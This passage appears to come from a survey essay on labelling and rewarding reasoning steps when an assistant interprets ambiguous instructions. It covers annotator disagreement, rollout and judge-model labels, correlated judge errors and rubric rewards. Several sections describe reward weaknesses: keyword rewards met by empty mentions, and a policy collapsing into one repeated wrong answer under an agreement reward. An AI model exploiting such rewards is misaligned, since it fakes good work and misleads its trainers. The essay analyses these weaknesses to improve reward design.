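| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.051 |
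| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.016 |

The fourth rule would have an average of 0.413 if one interpreter in twelve dissented on every response. The revised average of 0.033 is equivalent to one dissenter on about one response in twelve and none on the rest.

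That is a large improvement, but the first three revisions seem to achieve it by requiring less. Interpreters can reasonably disagree about whether a pancake recipe satisfies the original rule, since it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody would say it breaks the revised rule, since it doesn't condone torture either. He and colleagues acknowledge that this rule's meaning shifted (their discussion gives the two wordings in the wrong order, but the difference is the same). They also accept that the method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

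A change to the labelling guide could increase agreement between annotators but make the reward model worse. Suppose a team changes "positive if the context supports the step" to "positive unless the context contradicts the step". Annotators would probably agree much more often, because few steps contradict the context. But the reward model would then give high scores to almost any claim about what the user wanted, including claims with no evidence behind them.

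A team may revise its own labelling guide, and a company may revise its own policies, but neither may rewrite the user's instruction about the old drafts. An assistant has to act on that instruction as written or ask the user about it.

### Careless errors and reasoned differences

Before deciding what to do with a disputed step, a team should find out whether one of the labellers made a mistake. If a labeller rejected step 2 because they overlooked the word "client", correcting the label improves the data. But if they read the whole instruction and think the user wanted a tidy folder, they have a reasoned disagreement with the other labeller, and changing the label only replaces one person's view with another's.

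PRM800K's screening test, which required 75% agreement with the researchers' labels, counts both mistakes and differences in interpretation as errors. A team could keep a test of this kind for interpretation if it used only steps that someone can check, such as the claim that one file is the only signed copy. A labeller who often gets those wrong is careless or confused, but disagreement about step 2 shouldn't count against anyone.

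Repeating the task gives an estimate of how much carelessness there is. Suppose each labeller slips on 5% of steps, at random. If they label the same steps again after a few weeks, they will match their own earlier labels about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two labellers with identical views would match each other just as often. If they match on only 80% of steps, as in the kappa example, slips can't be the whole explanation. Let $d$ be the share of steps on which their considered views differ. They then match on such a step only if exactly one of them slips, so

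$$0.905(1-d) + 0.095d = 0.80$$

which gives $d \approx 0.13$. About 13 of the 100 steps would involve a reasoned difference. This is a rough estimate, because people may remember their earlier labels, and they probably slip more often on hard steps. They may also change their minds for good reasons, which Xu and colleagues list as a separate source of disagreement.

To help separate oversights from real disagreements about a step, each labeller could write a sentence citing the words or facts behind the label, then read the other's. Someone who missed a word will usually withdraw the label at once, while someone with a considered objection will usually repeat it. The team should also keep the original labels, since people sometimes give way to a confident colleague. Namazov and colleagues also had experts record low, medium or high confidence in their judgments. Opposite labels are more likely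 to reflect different views when both labellers are confident than when both are hesitant.

Patterns across many steps also help distinguish carelessness from disagreement about interpretation. Careless errors should be scattered, but a labeller who rejects step 2 because it appeals to the user's purpose will probably reject similar arguments elsewhere. If labellers keep splitting into the same two groups, the team has probably found two schools of interpretation.

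The judge models in the study of Claude's constitution gave a verdict and a confidence score without explanation, and always chose their most probable output. Rerunning them would mostly have reproduced the same verdicts. The study can therefore show that the models disagreed, but not how much of the disagreement would have remained if they had reconsidered their verdicts.

### Training on disputed steps

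Once it has corrected the careless errors, the team has several options for the steps that remain in dispute.

Discarding the disputed steps is the simplest option, and Uesato and colleagues did something similar with about 20% of their mathematical data. In the kappa example, this would leave 75 positive and five negative labels, so the team would lose 20 of the 25 steps that anyone had objected to. In the folder example, the team would probably keep the fact about the signed copy and lose the argument about the client. Discarding therefore makes sense only when a step is garbled or the context is missing.

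Majority labels keep those steps but hide the dispute, because a step that six of ten people accept gets the same label as one that all ten accept. The labels also depend on who the labellers are. If six of the ten are purposivists, the PRM will learn purposivism even though nobody chose it.

Majority labels can even be inconsistent from one step to the next. Suppose an assistant writes three steps: "old" means superseded; a later, unsigned version has superseded the signed copy; so the instruction covers the signed copy. The first labeller accepts all three steps. The second accepts the first step but thinks an unsigned version can't supersede a signed one. The third accepts the second step but thinks "old" means old by date, and notes that someone saved the signed copy last week. Two of the three labellers accept the first step and two accept the second, but two reject the conclusion that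 follows from them. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The labelling rule suggested at the end of the previous section avoids it here, because labellers who assume the earlier steps are right would all accept the conclusion.

A soft label records the share of labellers who accept a step, so step 2 might get 0.6 instead of 1. This keeps more information, but the estimate is poor when the panel is small. If 60% of all suitable labellers would accept a step, the share in a random panel of three will typically be off by about 0.28, and in a panel of ten by about 0.15. A large dataset partly solves this problem, because even one label per step gives the PRM the right target on average if the team assigns labellers to steps at random. The team still needs several labellers on a sample of steps to see where they disagree.

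Soft labels cause trouble when someone multiplies the step scores to rate a whole response. If the folder response gets 0.95 for three of its steps and 0.6 for the two disputed ones, its overall score is about 0.31, compared with 0.77 if all five had scored 0.95. The PRM's scores would accurately reflect the labellers' views, but an assistant that explained its reading would still score lower than one that kept to checkable facts. Anyone who uses soft labels needs a way to combine scores that doesn't treat a disputed step as a probable error.

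If the labellers fall into clear schools, the team could train one PRM for each. A textualist PRM and a purposivist PRM would each learn from more consistent labels, and a gap between their scores would show that a step depends on a choice of method. In an exploratory test with one model, He and colleagues found that three or four of their strategies captured most of the disagreement, so a project might not need many schools. But each PRM would have fewer labels to learn from, and having fewer labels probably hurt the single-subject PRMs that Lee and colleagues trained. A single PRM with the school's name as part of its input could share data between schools. Either way, someone must decide which school's score to use when an assistant has to act.

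The last option is to choose one strategy before labelling starts. The labelling guide might require labellers to follow the user's evident purpose, and to use the ordinary meaning if that purpose is unclear. This takes less work than training several models, and all labellers then answer the same question. It also makes the choice of method explicit, so other people can object to it.

### Consistent labels and correct ones

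Telling all labellers to use the same strategy produces agreement without showing that the agreed reading is right. If the guide tells them to take "old" in its most ordinary sense, which is arguably old by date, all ten labellers may well reject step 2. Kappa would improve, but the user would be no more likely to have meant old by date.

Lawyers reply that consistency is valuable in itself. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, courts follow earlier rulings even when some judges would now decide differently. He et al. point out that this makes the law more stable and predictable and limits the discretion of individual judges. The same would be true of an assistant. Users who know how it interprets "old" can word their instructions accordingly, and two people who make the same request get the same result.

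This reply works well for a company policy, because many people rely on the policy and the company is entitled to say how it should be read. It is much weaker for an instruction that a user typed once in a few seconds. That user has no earlier ruling to rely on, and the deleted file is gone permanently whether or not the misreading was predictable. Courts also have appeals and can overturn their own precedents, while He and colleagues note that the methods used to train language models have no comparable safeguards.

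A labelling team could build a modest version of that safeguard by asking a sample of users what they meant. If users reject the fixed strategy's readings more often than the alternative's, the team should change the strategy, even if its labellers agree closely.

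## Labelling steps automatically without an answer key

Paying people to label interpretive steps would be slow and expensive even if they agreed on the labels. The automatic methods used in mathematics either have a model finish a partial solution and check its final answer, or ask a judge model to assess each step. Both methods normally rely on an answer key. A few recent methods don't, but they have been tested only on mathematics.

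### Rollouts with an answer key

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, borrowed an idea from game-playing programs and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate that potential, a model writes several completions from the step onwards, and a program compares each final answer with the key. If $a_j$ is the final answer of completion $j$, $N$ is the number of completions and $a^*$ is the correct answer, the soft label is the share of completions that are correct:

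$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(a_j = a^*)$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 if none is:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbb{I}(a_j = a^*)$$

If three of eight completions reach the right answer, the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without human labellers, using eight completions per step. To check the labels, they judged 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels based on four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86% of the time. Using more completions made the hard labels less accurate, apparently because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step. The labels were also worse when the model writing the completions hadn't trained on those questions, and an assistant given a new instruction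 hasn't trained on it either.

On MATH, a PRM trained on these labels still picked better solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The researchers thought this was because their dataset was larger and because GPT-4 had written the PRM800K solutions, whereas they were testing other models.

### Eight rollouts from the shared folder

Suppose a team tries this method on the request "Delete the old drafts from the shared folder before the client sees it." The team samples eight completions from the assistant's first step, in which the assistant notes that "old" may mean old by date or superseded. Six completions treat "old" as superseded, and two treat it as old by date.

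There is no key to compare them with. The program can still report 0.75 for one reading and 0.25 for the other, but those figures only show how often the policy model reaches each reading. A different policy model might produce the opposite figures for the same user and folder. If the team treats the more frequent reading as correct, every step that leads towards "old by date" will get a low soft label, however good its argument is.

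The figures are also rough. If the policy model's true preference is 75%, an estimate from eight rollouts will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. More rollouts would reduce this error, but they would still measure only the model's preference.

A step can also raise the figure by steering the policy model, regardless of how well the context supports that step. In step 2, the assistant writes that the words "before the client sees it" favour "superseded". Perhaps all eight completions then adopt that reading, and the figure rises from 0.75 to 1. But the assistant could have written "Drafts are usually short, so 'old' means superseded" with the same effect, because a language model tends to continue in line with what it has just written.

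Asking the user would provide a key for this one folder, but hard labels would still be unreliable. Suppose the user meant "superseded" and a step argues badly for "old by date", after which each completion has a 25% chance of switching back. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is

$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

so the bad step would get a positive label nine times out of ten. A competition problem has a huge number of possible wrong answers, so a completion rarely hits the right one by luck. With only two readings, luck is common.

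The key would also have to record the reading, not just the result. The two assistants in the opening section left the folder in the same state for different reasons, so a program that compared only the folder's final state would count completions based on either reading as correct.

### A good chance of success and a correct step

Rollout labels are questionable even in mathematics, where the answer key is reliable. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Rollouts produce labels for a value model. A correct step can get a low label because the problem is too hard for the model to finish, and a wrong step can get a high one because later steps repair or bypass the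 mistake.

The Alibaba team measured how much this matters. It labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a judge model, and trained a PRM on each set. It also trained one PRM on the published *Math-Shepherd* labels and another on PRM800K's human labels. The table gives each PRM's F1 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and its average accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions on seven mathematical benchmarks.

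| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Alibaba data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Alibaba data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the smallest dataset. The middle two rows give a cleaner comparison because only the labels differ, and the PRM trained on the judge model's labels scores about six points higher. These differences almost disappear in the last column, where the PRMs are within two points of each other and all score below plain majority voting (66.2%). A team that tested its PRM only by choosing answers could easily miss that it was bad at judging steps.

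On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Alibaba's rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on judge labels accepted 95.4%. This is consistent with sound steps having received negative labels because the problems were too hard to finish. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the first errors.

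The best way to combine step scores is further evidence that PRMs trained on rollouts predict the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues rated whole solutions, the last step's score worked best for these PRMs, while the product or minimum of all the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. If a PRM predicts the outcome, its last score would be expected to work best because it takes the whole solution into account.

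ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Of two PRMs built on the same base model, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. This is the result most relevant to interpretation, where such cases are probably common because several readings often lead to the same action.

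Alibaba kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did roughly as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The filter works because the two methods use different evidence. Rollouts test whether a step leads to the known answer, and the judge tests whether the step looks valid. Without an answer key, each method would show its own model's preferred reading, and the filter would mostly keep the steps on which the two models' preferences happen to match.

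### Judge models without the answer

A judge model at least reads the step itself, so in principle it can reject a bad argument for a popular interpretation. Its usefulness here depends on how well it can do this without being given the answer.

The best-known evidence is the VersaPRM test described earlier, in which Zeng and colleagues removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the judge's prompt. Of the 30 responses that the judge had originally labelled error-free, it agreed with the researchers on about 25 with the full prompt, but on only two without that information. On 60 responses that it had labelled faulty, agreement dropped only from 70% to 62%.

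The second result is probably not reassuring, because a judge that finds fault with almost every response will still agree with people about most of the faulty ones.

The sample is also small, so chance could explain the fall from about 42 to 37 on the faulty responses, though it can't plausibly explain the fall from 25 responses to two. Finding out how much of the decline came from the missing answer would require testing two more prompts, one with only the definitions and one with only the answer.

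A later experiment in mathematics comes closer to isolating the effect of having the correct answer. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a judge model check solutions either with or without the correct answer and trained a PRM on each set of checks. The PRM trained on checks made with the answer scored 66.4 F1 on ProcessBench, only 2.5 points more than the 63.9 of the PRM trained on checks made without it. For PRMs that also write out their reasons, the difference was 3.4 points.

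So the missing answer may not have been the main cause of VersaPRM's collapse. But the later experiment used a newer judge, and a judge that is good at mathematics can often work out the answer itself. No judge can determine which files the user meant if the instruction and context leave it unclear.

### Sixteen checks by the same judge

Rahman and colleagues then tried to label steps without the answer by having the judge check each solution repeatedly. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematical problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, with random sampling so that the checks differed. For each step, a program took the majority verdict. It then randomly picked one check that matched those verdicts on every step and used it as a training example. The resulting PRM learned to produce such checks.

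That PRM scored 67.5 F1, compared with 66.4 for the version whose judge had the correct answers. This is impressive for a method without an answer key, but the lead is small. The version with answers also seems to have used only one check per solution. Sixteen checks with the answer might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that voting makes the answer redundant. The gain of 3.6 points over a single check without the answer is more informative, because it suggests that voting removes a good share of the judge's random errors.

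The paper's conclusion suggests using the method where there is no ground truth, such as in ethical reasoning. Its limitations section notes that every experiment was on mathematics, where correctness can be checked objectively.

Another experiment in the paper shows that even there, answers can agree and still be wrong. The researchers had a policy model write 16 solutions to a problem and treated the most frequent final answer as correct. At first, rewarding the model for matching that answer worked about as well as using the answer key. After 150 training steps, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that agreement is useful for preparing training data but unstable as a direct reward.

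### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, don't ask the judge for a written verdict. They insert a plus sign after each step they provisionally treat as correct and a minus sign after the first one they treat as wrong, and then measure how probable a language model finds those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

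$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps.

Suppose a model gives the five steps of the folder response plus-probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives 0.43 for "no error". An error at step 2 gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and every other position gets less, so the response is labelled sound. Another model tends to read "old" as old by date and gives step 2 a probability of only 0.3, with the other four unchanged. "No error" then falls to 0.18 and an error at step 2 rises to 0.63, so the response is labelled as having an error at step 2 only because the second model prefers a different reading of "old".

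The method also scores solutions in batches of about 13. The language model reads them in order with their proposed labels, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A PRM built on the same language model proposes the labels, and reinforcement learning rewards it for labels that make the whole batch probable under that same model.

The trained PRM averaged about 48 F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with about 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately. This is a substantial improvement for a method that uses no labels. The paper acknowledges that the best PRMs trained on labels still find errors better, but argues that this one is competitive for choosing answers and for training.

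The batch score could become very high if every solution in the batch had the same label, such as "no error" or "error at step 1", whatever the solutions contained. After a run of identical labels, the model predicts another. The researchers corrected this flaw by adding a penalty when roughly three-quarters of a batch falls into those two categories.

That penalty works against uniform labels but wouldn't necessarily stop a consistent bias. If the labels reject every argument that appeals to the user's purpose, a model could learn to predict them from the earlier examples. The penalty would rarely apply if such arguments turn up at different steps in different responses. In mathematics, the easiest pattern for the model to recognise is presumably the rejection of steps that contain mistakes, but in interpretation it could just as easily recognise the rejection of steps that conflict with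 a particular school of thought.

### When agreement is evidence

*SPARK* relies on checks agreeing, and the batch method on labels being consistent with one another. Whether either would work for interpretation depends on why the judgments agree.

Suppose a judge model picks the reading the user intended 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent from one check to the next. If 12 of 16 checks favour "superseded" and four favour "old by date", this result is much more likely if the user meant "superseded":

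$$\frac{0.7^{12} \times 0.3^{4}}{0.3^{12} \times 0.7^{4}} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{8} \approx 880$$

Someone who began with even odds should now be almost certain.

Now suppose the judge chooses the "superseded" reading 75% of the time, whatever the user meant. A split of 12 to 4 is then the expected result under both hypotheses and equally likely under each. The likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who began with even odds should still have even odds. A thousand checks would split about 750 to 250 and still provide no evidence about what the user meant.

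A real judge is probably somewhere in between. If it chooses "superseded" 80% of the time when the user meant that and 65% of the time when the user meant "old by date", then a 12 to 4 split gives a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.65}\right)^{12} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.35}\right)^{4} \approx 1.3$$

which is hardly any evidence. The same vote can therefore be worth almost everything or almost nothing, and the vote itself doesn't show which. Someone has to find out how the judge votes when each reading is the intended one, and that requires asking users.

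A positive label might instead mean that the text and context support the step, the standard recommended earlier. The judges could still agree because they share a mistaken idea of what counts as support.

Using different models in place of repeated checks should help, but less than the number of models suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives nearly the same figure. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their effective number is

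$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so at the same correlation even a thousand judges would count for fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 for a panel of nine. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. The errors in sixteen checks by a single model are probably even more alike.

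In mathematics, wrong answers tend to scatter, so a repeated answer is often right. On legal questions, however, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The benchmark could detect these shared mistakes because its questions have settled answers. If the instructions were ambiguous, the same mistakes would look like consensus.

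Automatic judges can make the same mistakes because they read in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automatic judge that score text against written criteria and finds that they tend to err in the same places. One possible explanation it mentions is that every judge reads the criteria too literally, but its data can't separate this from other causes, including disagreement among the human raters.

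Models don't share every bias. The five judges that applied rules from Claude's constitution often disagreed, and steps on which judges split are good candidates for human review. When judges agree, a team could test the label harder by instructing some to read narrowly and others broadly, as He and colleagues did with their interpretive strategies. If both groups accept step 2, its label at least doesn't depend on the choice between those two methods.

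Some steps don't need this precaution. Repeated checks should work well for step 3, because the folder either contains another signed copy or it doesn't. They should also work reasonably well for judging whether a conclusion follows from a reading that the labelling guide specifies. The difficulty is mainly with steps that choose a reading. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* observes that learned verification can enrich an available target but doesn't change where the target comes from. The target for mathematical steps comes from mathematics that the judge has already learned, but the target for choosing a reading has to come from users or from people who apply an agreed standard.

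Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For instructions like the one about the folder, a team could build that set by asking a few hundred users what they meant. The team could then check how often a unanimous panel had chosen the wrong reading, and use that to decide which kinds of step the panel may label alone.

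## Scoring steps against written criteria

A team can learn the right reading of an instruction by asking the user what they meant, but it can't ask about every instruction. For the rest, it can replace correct and incorrect labels with a rubric, which is a list, written in advance, of what a good step does. A judge model then checks each step against the rubric.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls for criteria that are explicit, organised, distinct and independently checkable. It classes the PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* methods as "holistic" because each step gets a single overall verdict. A finer rubric replaces "Is step 2 good?" with several narrower questions, such as "Does step 2 cite anything from the instruction?", which people may find easier to agree on.

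### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and the judge records $s_k = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for questions in mathematics, science and other subjects with known answers. OpenAI's o3 model first writes a reference solution to each question, and the researchers discard solutions with a wrong final answer. o3 then uses each remaining solution to write factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which check the logic.

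A response that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward, whatever its process. The researchers chose this rule to avoid penalizing a model for reaching a right answer by an unexpected route. The rule would work badly for the shared folder, because an assistant that left the right files in place for a bad reason would also get the full reward.

### Letting the context choose the criteria

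A score for the whole response doesn't show which step was responsible for it. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a model that can search for evidence before answering medical questions. The paper takes five dimensions from evidence-based medicine and uses simple rules to decide which ones apply to each step.

| Dimension | What the criteria check | Steps they apply to |
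|---|---|---|
| Ask | The step states a clear clinical question | The first step |
| Acquire | The step looks for relevant evidence | Any step that searches |
| Appraise | The step judges how relevant the evidence is and what it supports | Any step that follows a successful search |
| Apply | The step relates the evidence to the patient | Any step that follows a successful search |
| Assess | The step reviews the reasoning and the decision | The step that answers |

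A step can fall under several dimensions. The judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, gets the step, the evidence just retrieved and the applicable criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. A program combines the marks into a step reward $r_{i,k}$ for step $k$ of response $i$, then compares it with the rewards of steps that other responses took in a similar situation:

$$A^{P}_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation} + \epsilon}$$

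The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result is an advantage, the number that tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage a piece of text. The program adds it to an advantage for the final answer:

$$A_{i,k} = A^{O}_i + \lambda A^{P}_{i,k}$$

Here $A^{O}_i$ depends only on whether response $i$ ended in the right answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

The table below gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

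| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer, plus criteria scored for the whole response | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer, plus criteria scored for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The criteria barely helped until the researchers attached them to steps. When the models had first trained on worked examples, the gain over the answer-only reward fell to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. The larger model also met many more of the criteria after training; its score for Apply, for example, rose from 23.3 to 41.4. But the gain in accuracy is better evidence than these scores, because the training rewarded the criteria directly.

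All seven benchmarks have answer keys, but the criteria do test some interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, a 12-year-old has four numb patches of skin, and the guideline for leprosy prescribes two or three drugs depending on the number of patches. The comparison model skipped the count and chose three drugs. The trained model applied the guideline's six-patch threshold for three drugs and chose two. Fitting a written category to a case is an interpretive task, but here the judge could check the result by counting.

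Rules of this kind would suit the folder example, where criteria about readings could apply to the first step, criteria about facts to any step after the assistant lists the files, and criteria about caution to the last step before it changes a file. They would also help with unstated choices, since a first step that assumes "old" means old by date without saying so would fail a criterion that requires the possible readings.

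### Letting the judge choose the step

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each mathematical problem, with three types of item. SUGGEST items describe sound practice, PITFALL items describe known errors, and BONUS items describe valuable extras such as checking the result by another method. The judge decides whether each item applies to the response and which step it concerns.

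Each type has a fixed total (0.8 for SUGGEST, −1.0 for PITFALL and 1.0 for BONUS), divided equally among its items. With four SUGGEST items and two PITFALL items, each sound practice adds 0.2 to its step and each error subtracts 0.5. The program then compares step $k$ with step $k$ of the other responses to the same problem. Suppose step 2 scores 0.4 in two responses and −0.5 in a third. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.42, so the normalised scores are about 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The program adds these normalised scores to an advantage for the final answer, as in *FaithMed*.

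With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 3.57 points higher on six mathematical benchmarks than a method that gives the whole response one rubric score. The gain was 2.75 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, a competition exam, the share of responses with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

Xie and colleagues also counted wrong steps in about 1,000 solutions written before this training. Half of the 388 solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. This supports the view of Lightman and colleagues, against that of Uesato and colleagues, that right answers reached by bad steps are common in harder mathematics.

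The method would need changes to work for interpretation. Step 2 of one response may argue for a reading while step 2 of another counts files, so comparing steps by their position would be meaningless. *FaithMed* compares steps in similar situations, which is safer. The method also doesn't penalize omissions, because an unmet SUGGEST item scores zero and no step loses points. To penalize an omission, a team would have to write it as an error, such as "acts on a reading without stating it".

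Both systems also fail to correct a fault that every sampled response shares. If every response takes "old" to mean superseded without giving a reason, all the comparable steps get the same score, so their normalised scores are zero and training does not discourage the fault.

### Where the criteria come from

*FaithMed* developed 26 initial criteria with clinicians, then used a program to prune them based on 300 example responses. The program merged criteria whose results were strongly correlated, removed those that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of responses met, and flagged for rewriting any that were inapplicable more than 80% of the time. Three rounds left 15 criteria, which a medical expert then edited.

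Pruning makes sense for a training signal, because a criterion that every response meets can't distinguish good responses from bad. It would be risky for the folder, because a criterion about asking before an irreversible deletion guards against the worst mistake, even if it applies to only a few instructions and most assistants might already meet it.

Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 write their criteria. For each of about 16,000 problems, the model produced several solutions, a program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and GPT-5 compared the two groups to identify how they differed. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) similarly collected about 250 errors for each technical domain from wrong solutions. Their judge rejects any new solution that contains one of these errors. Used as a training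 reward, the method approached the accuracy of training on verified answers while using less than 20% as many verified answers.

These procedures start by separating right answers from wrong ones, which nobody can do for the folder without asking the user. Weir and colleagues also summarise each solution before judging it, keeping only the steps that influenced the final answer. In mathematics this removes abandoned attempts. A summary of an interpretation might leave out a reading that the assistant considered and rejected, which is evidence that it considered more than one.

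### Rewards for legal factors and legal words

The two legal systems introduced earlier use criteria that are closer to interpretation in subject, though not always in what they measure.

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, the reward combines a judge model's score $P_r$ for the list of sentencing factors with a score $O_r$ for the predicted sentence:

$$R = (1-\lambda_r)O_r + \lambda_r P_r$$

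The court's actual sentence is the answer key. Sentences are grouped into ten ranges, and $O_r$ is 1 if the prediction falls in the same range as the court's sentence and 0 otherwise.

Some factors require interpretation. To decide whether a theft was pickpocketing, the model has to determine whether it happened in a public place and whether the victim was carrying the property. If the thief took a purse from a bag on the next seat of a bus, it is arguable whether the victim was carrying it. The reward makes the model state its conclusion on such points, so a judge can at least see the conclusion. But the score is for the list of factors, and the model can list "pickpocketing" without explaining why a purse in a bag on the next seat counts as carried.

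The keyword reward that Zhang and colleagues built for compensation cases only counts required terms and doesn't check how the legal argument uses them. A response can therefore earn credit for "liability" by saying that liability doesn't matter.

The rest of the reward limits the damage. It is

$$r_2 = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{law}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ depends on whether the final amount matches the answer key, and $r_{\text{law}}$ is the share of required terms that appear in the response. A correct amount in the right format with none of the keywords earns 1.1, while a wrong amount with all of them earns 0.2.

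The protection is weaker than it appears from those figures. The training method compares four responses to the same question and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all four amounts are wrong, the rewards differ only by format and keywords, and the rescaling makes those small differences count as much as correctness would. This stage of training also uses only questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. There would be no $r_{\text{correct}}$ for the folder, so an assistant could earn the full reward by including words such as "context" and "irreversible".

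### Moral dilemmas without an answer key

All the systems discussed so far had an answer key. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses written criteria to score reasoning about moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition has to decide whether to go on when a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness.

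Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important. One of the most important criteria for the expedition asks whether the reasoning weighs at least two competing values, such as research success and a colleague's well-being. A second expert reviewed every rubric. As the paper describes it, a perfect response meets every positive criterion and no negative one. That corresponds to the score

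$$s = \frac{\sum_{j} |p_j|\, c_j}{\sum_{j} |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. (The formula printed in the paper uses a scale from −1 to 1.)

Two experts who independently checked models' responses against the criteria reached a kappa of 0.75. That is far above the 0.12 for two judge models on reasoning steps in *PRO-Step* and the average of 0.24 for legal experts highlighting facts. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the higher kappa suggests that people can agree on whether a response meets a written criterion even when the question is disputed. It doesn't show whether two experts would have written the same criteria.

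Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria favour one answer to a dilemma. For each of 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for a randomly assigned side, and another group did the same for the opposite side. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the criteria don't favour either line of reasoning.

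The random assignment makes this test much weaker than it looks. Even if every rubric strongly favoured one side, the first group would have argued for that side in about half of the dilemmas and the second group in the other half, so the averages would be about equal. A better test would measure the gap between the two arguments within each dilemma and compare it with the gap between two strong arguments for the same side.

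The criteria test more than vocabulary, since many concern how considerations bear on one another. Saying more also raises the score. In three of the model families, the smallest model tested scored highest. The researchers think this may be because smaller models write out more of their reasoning.

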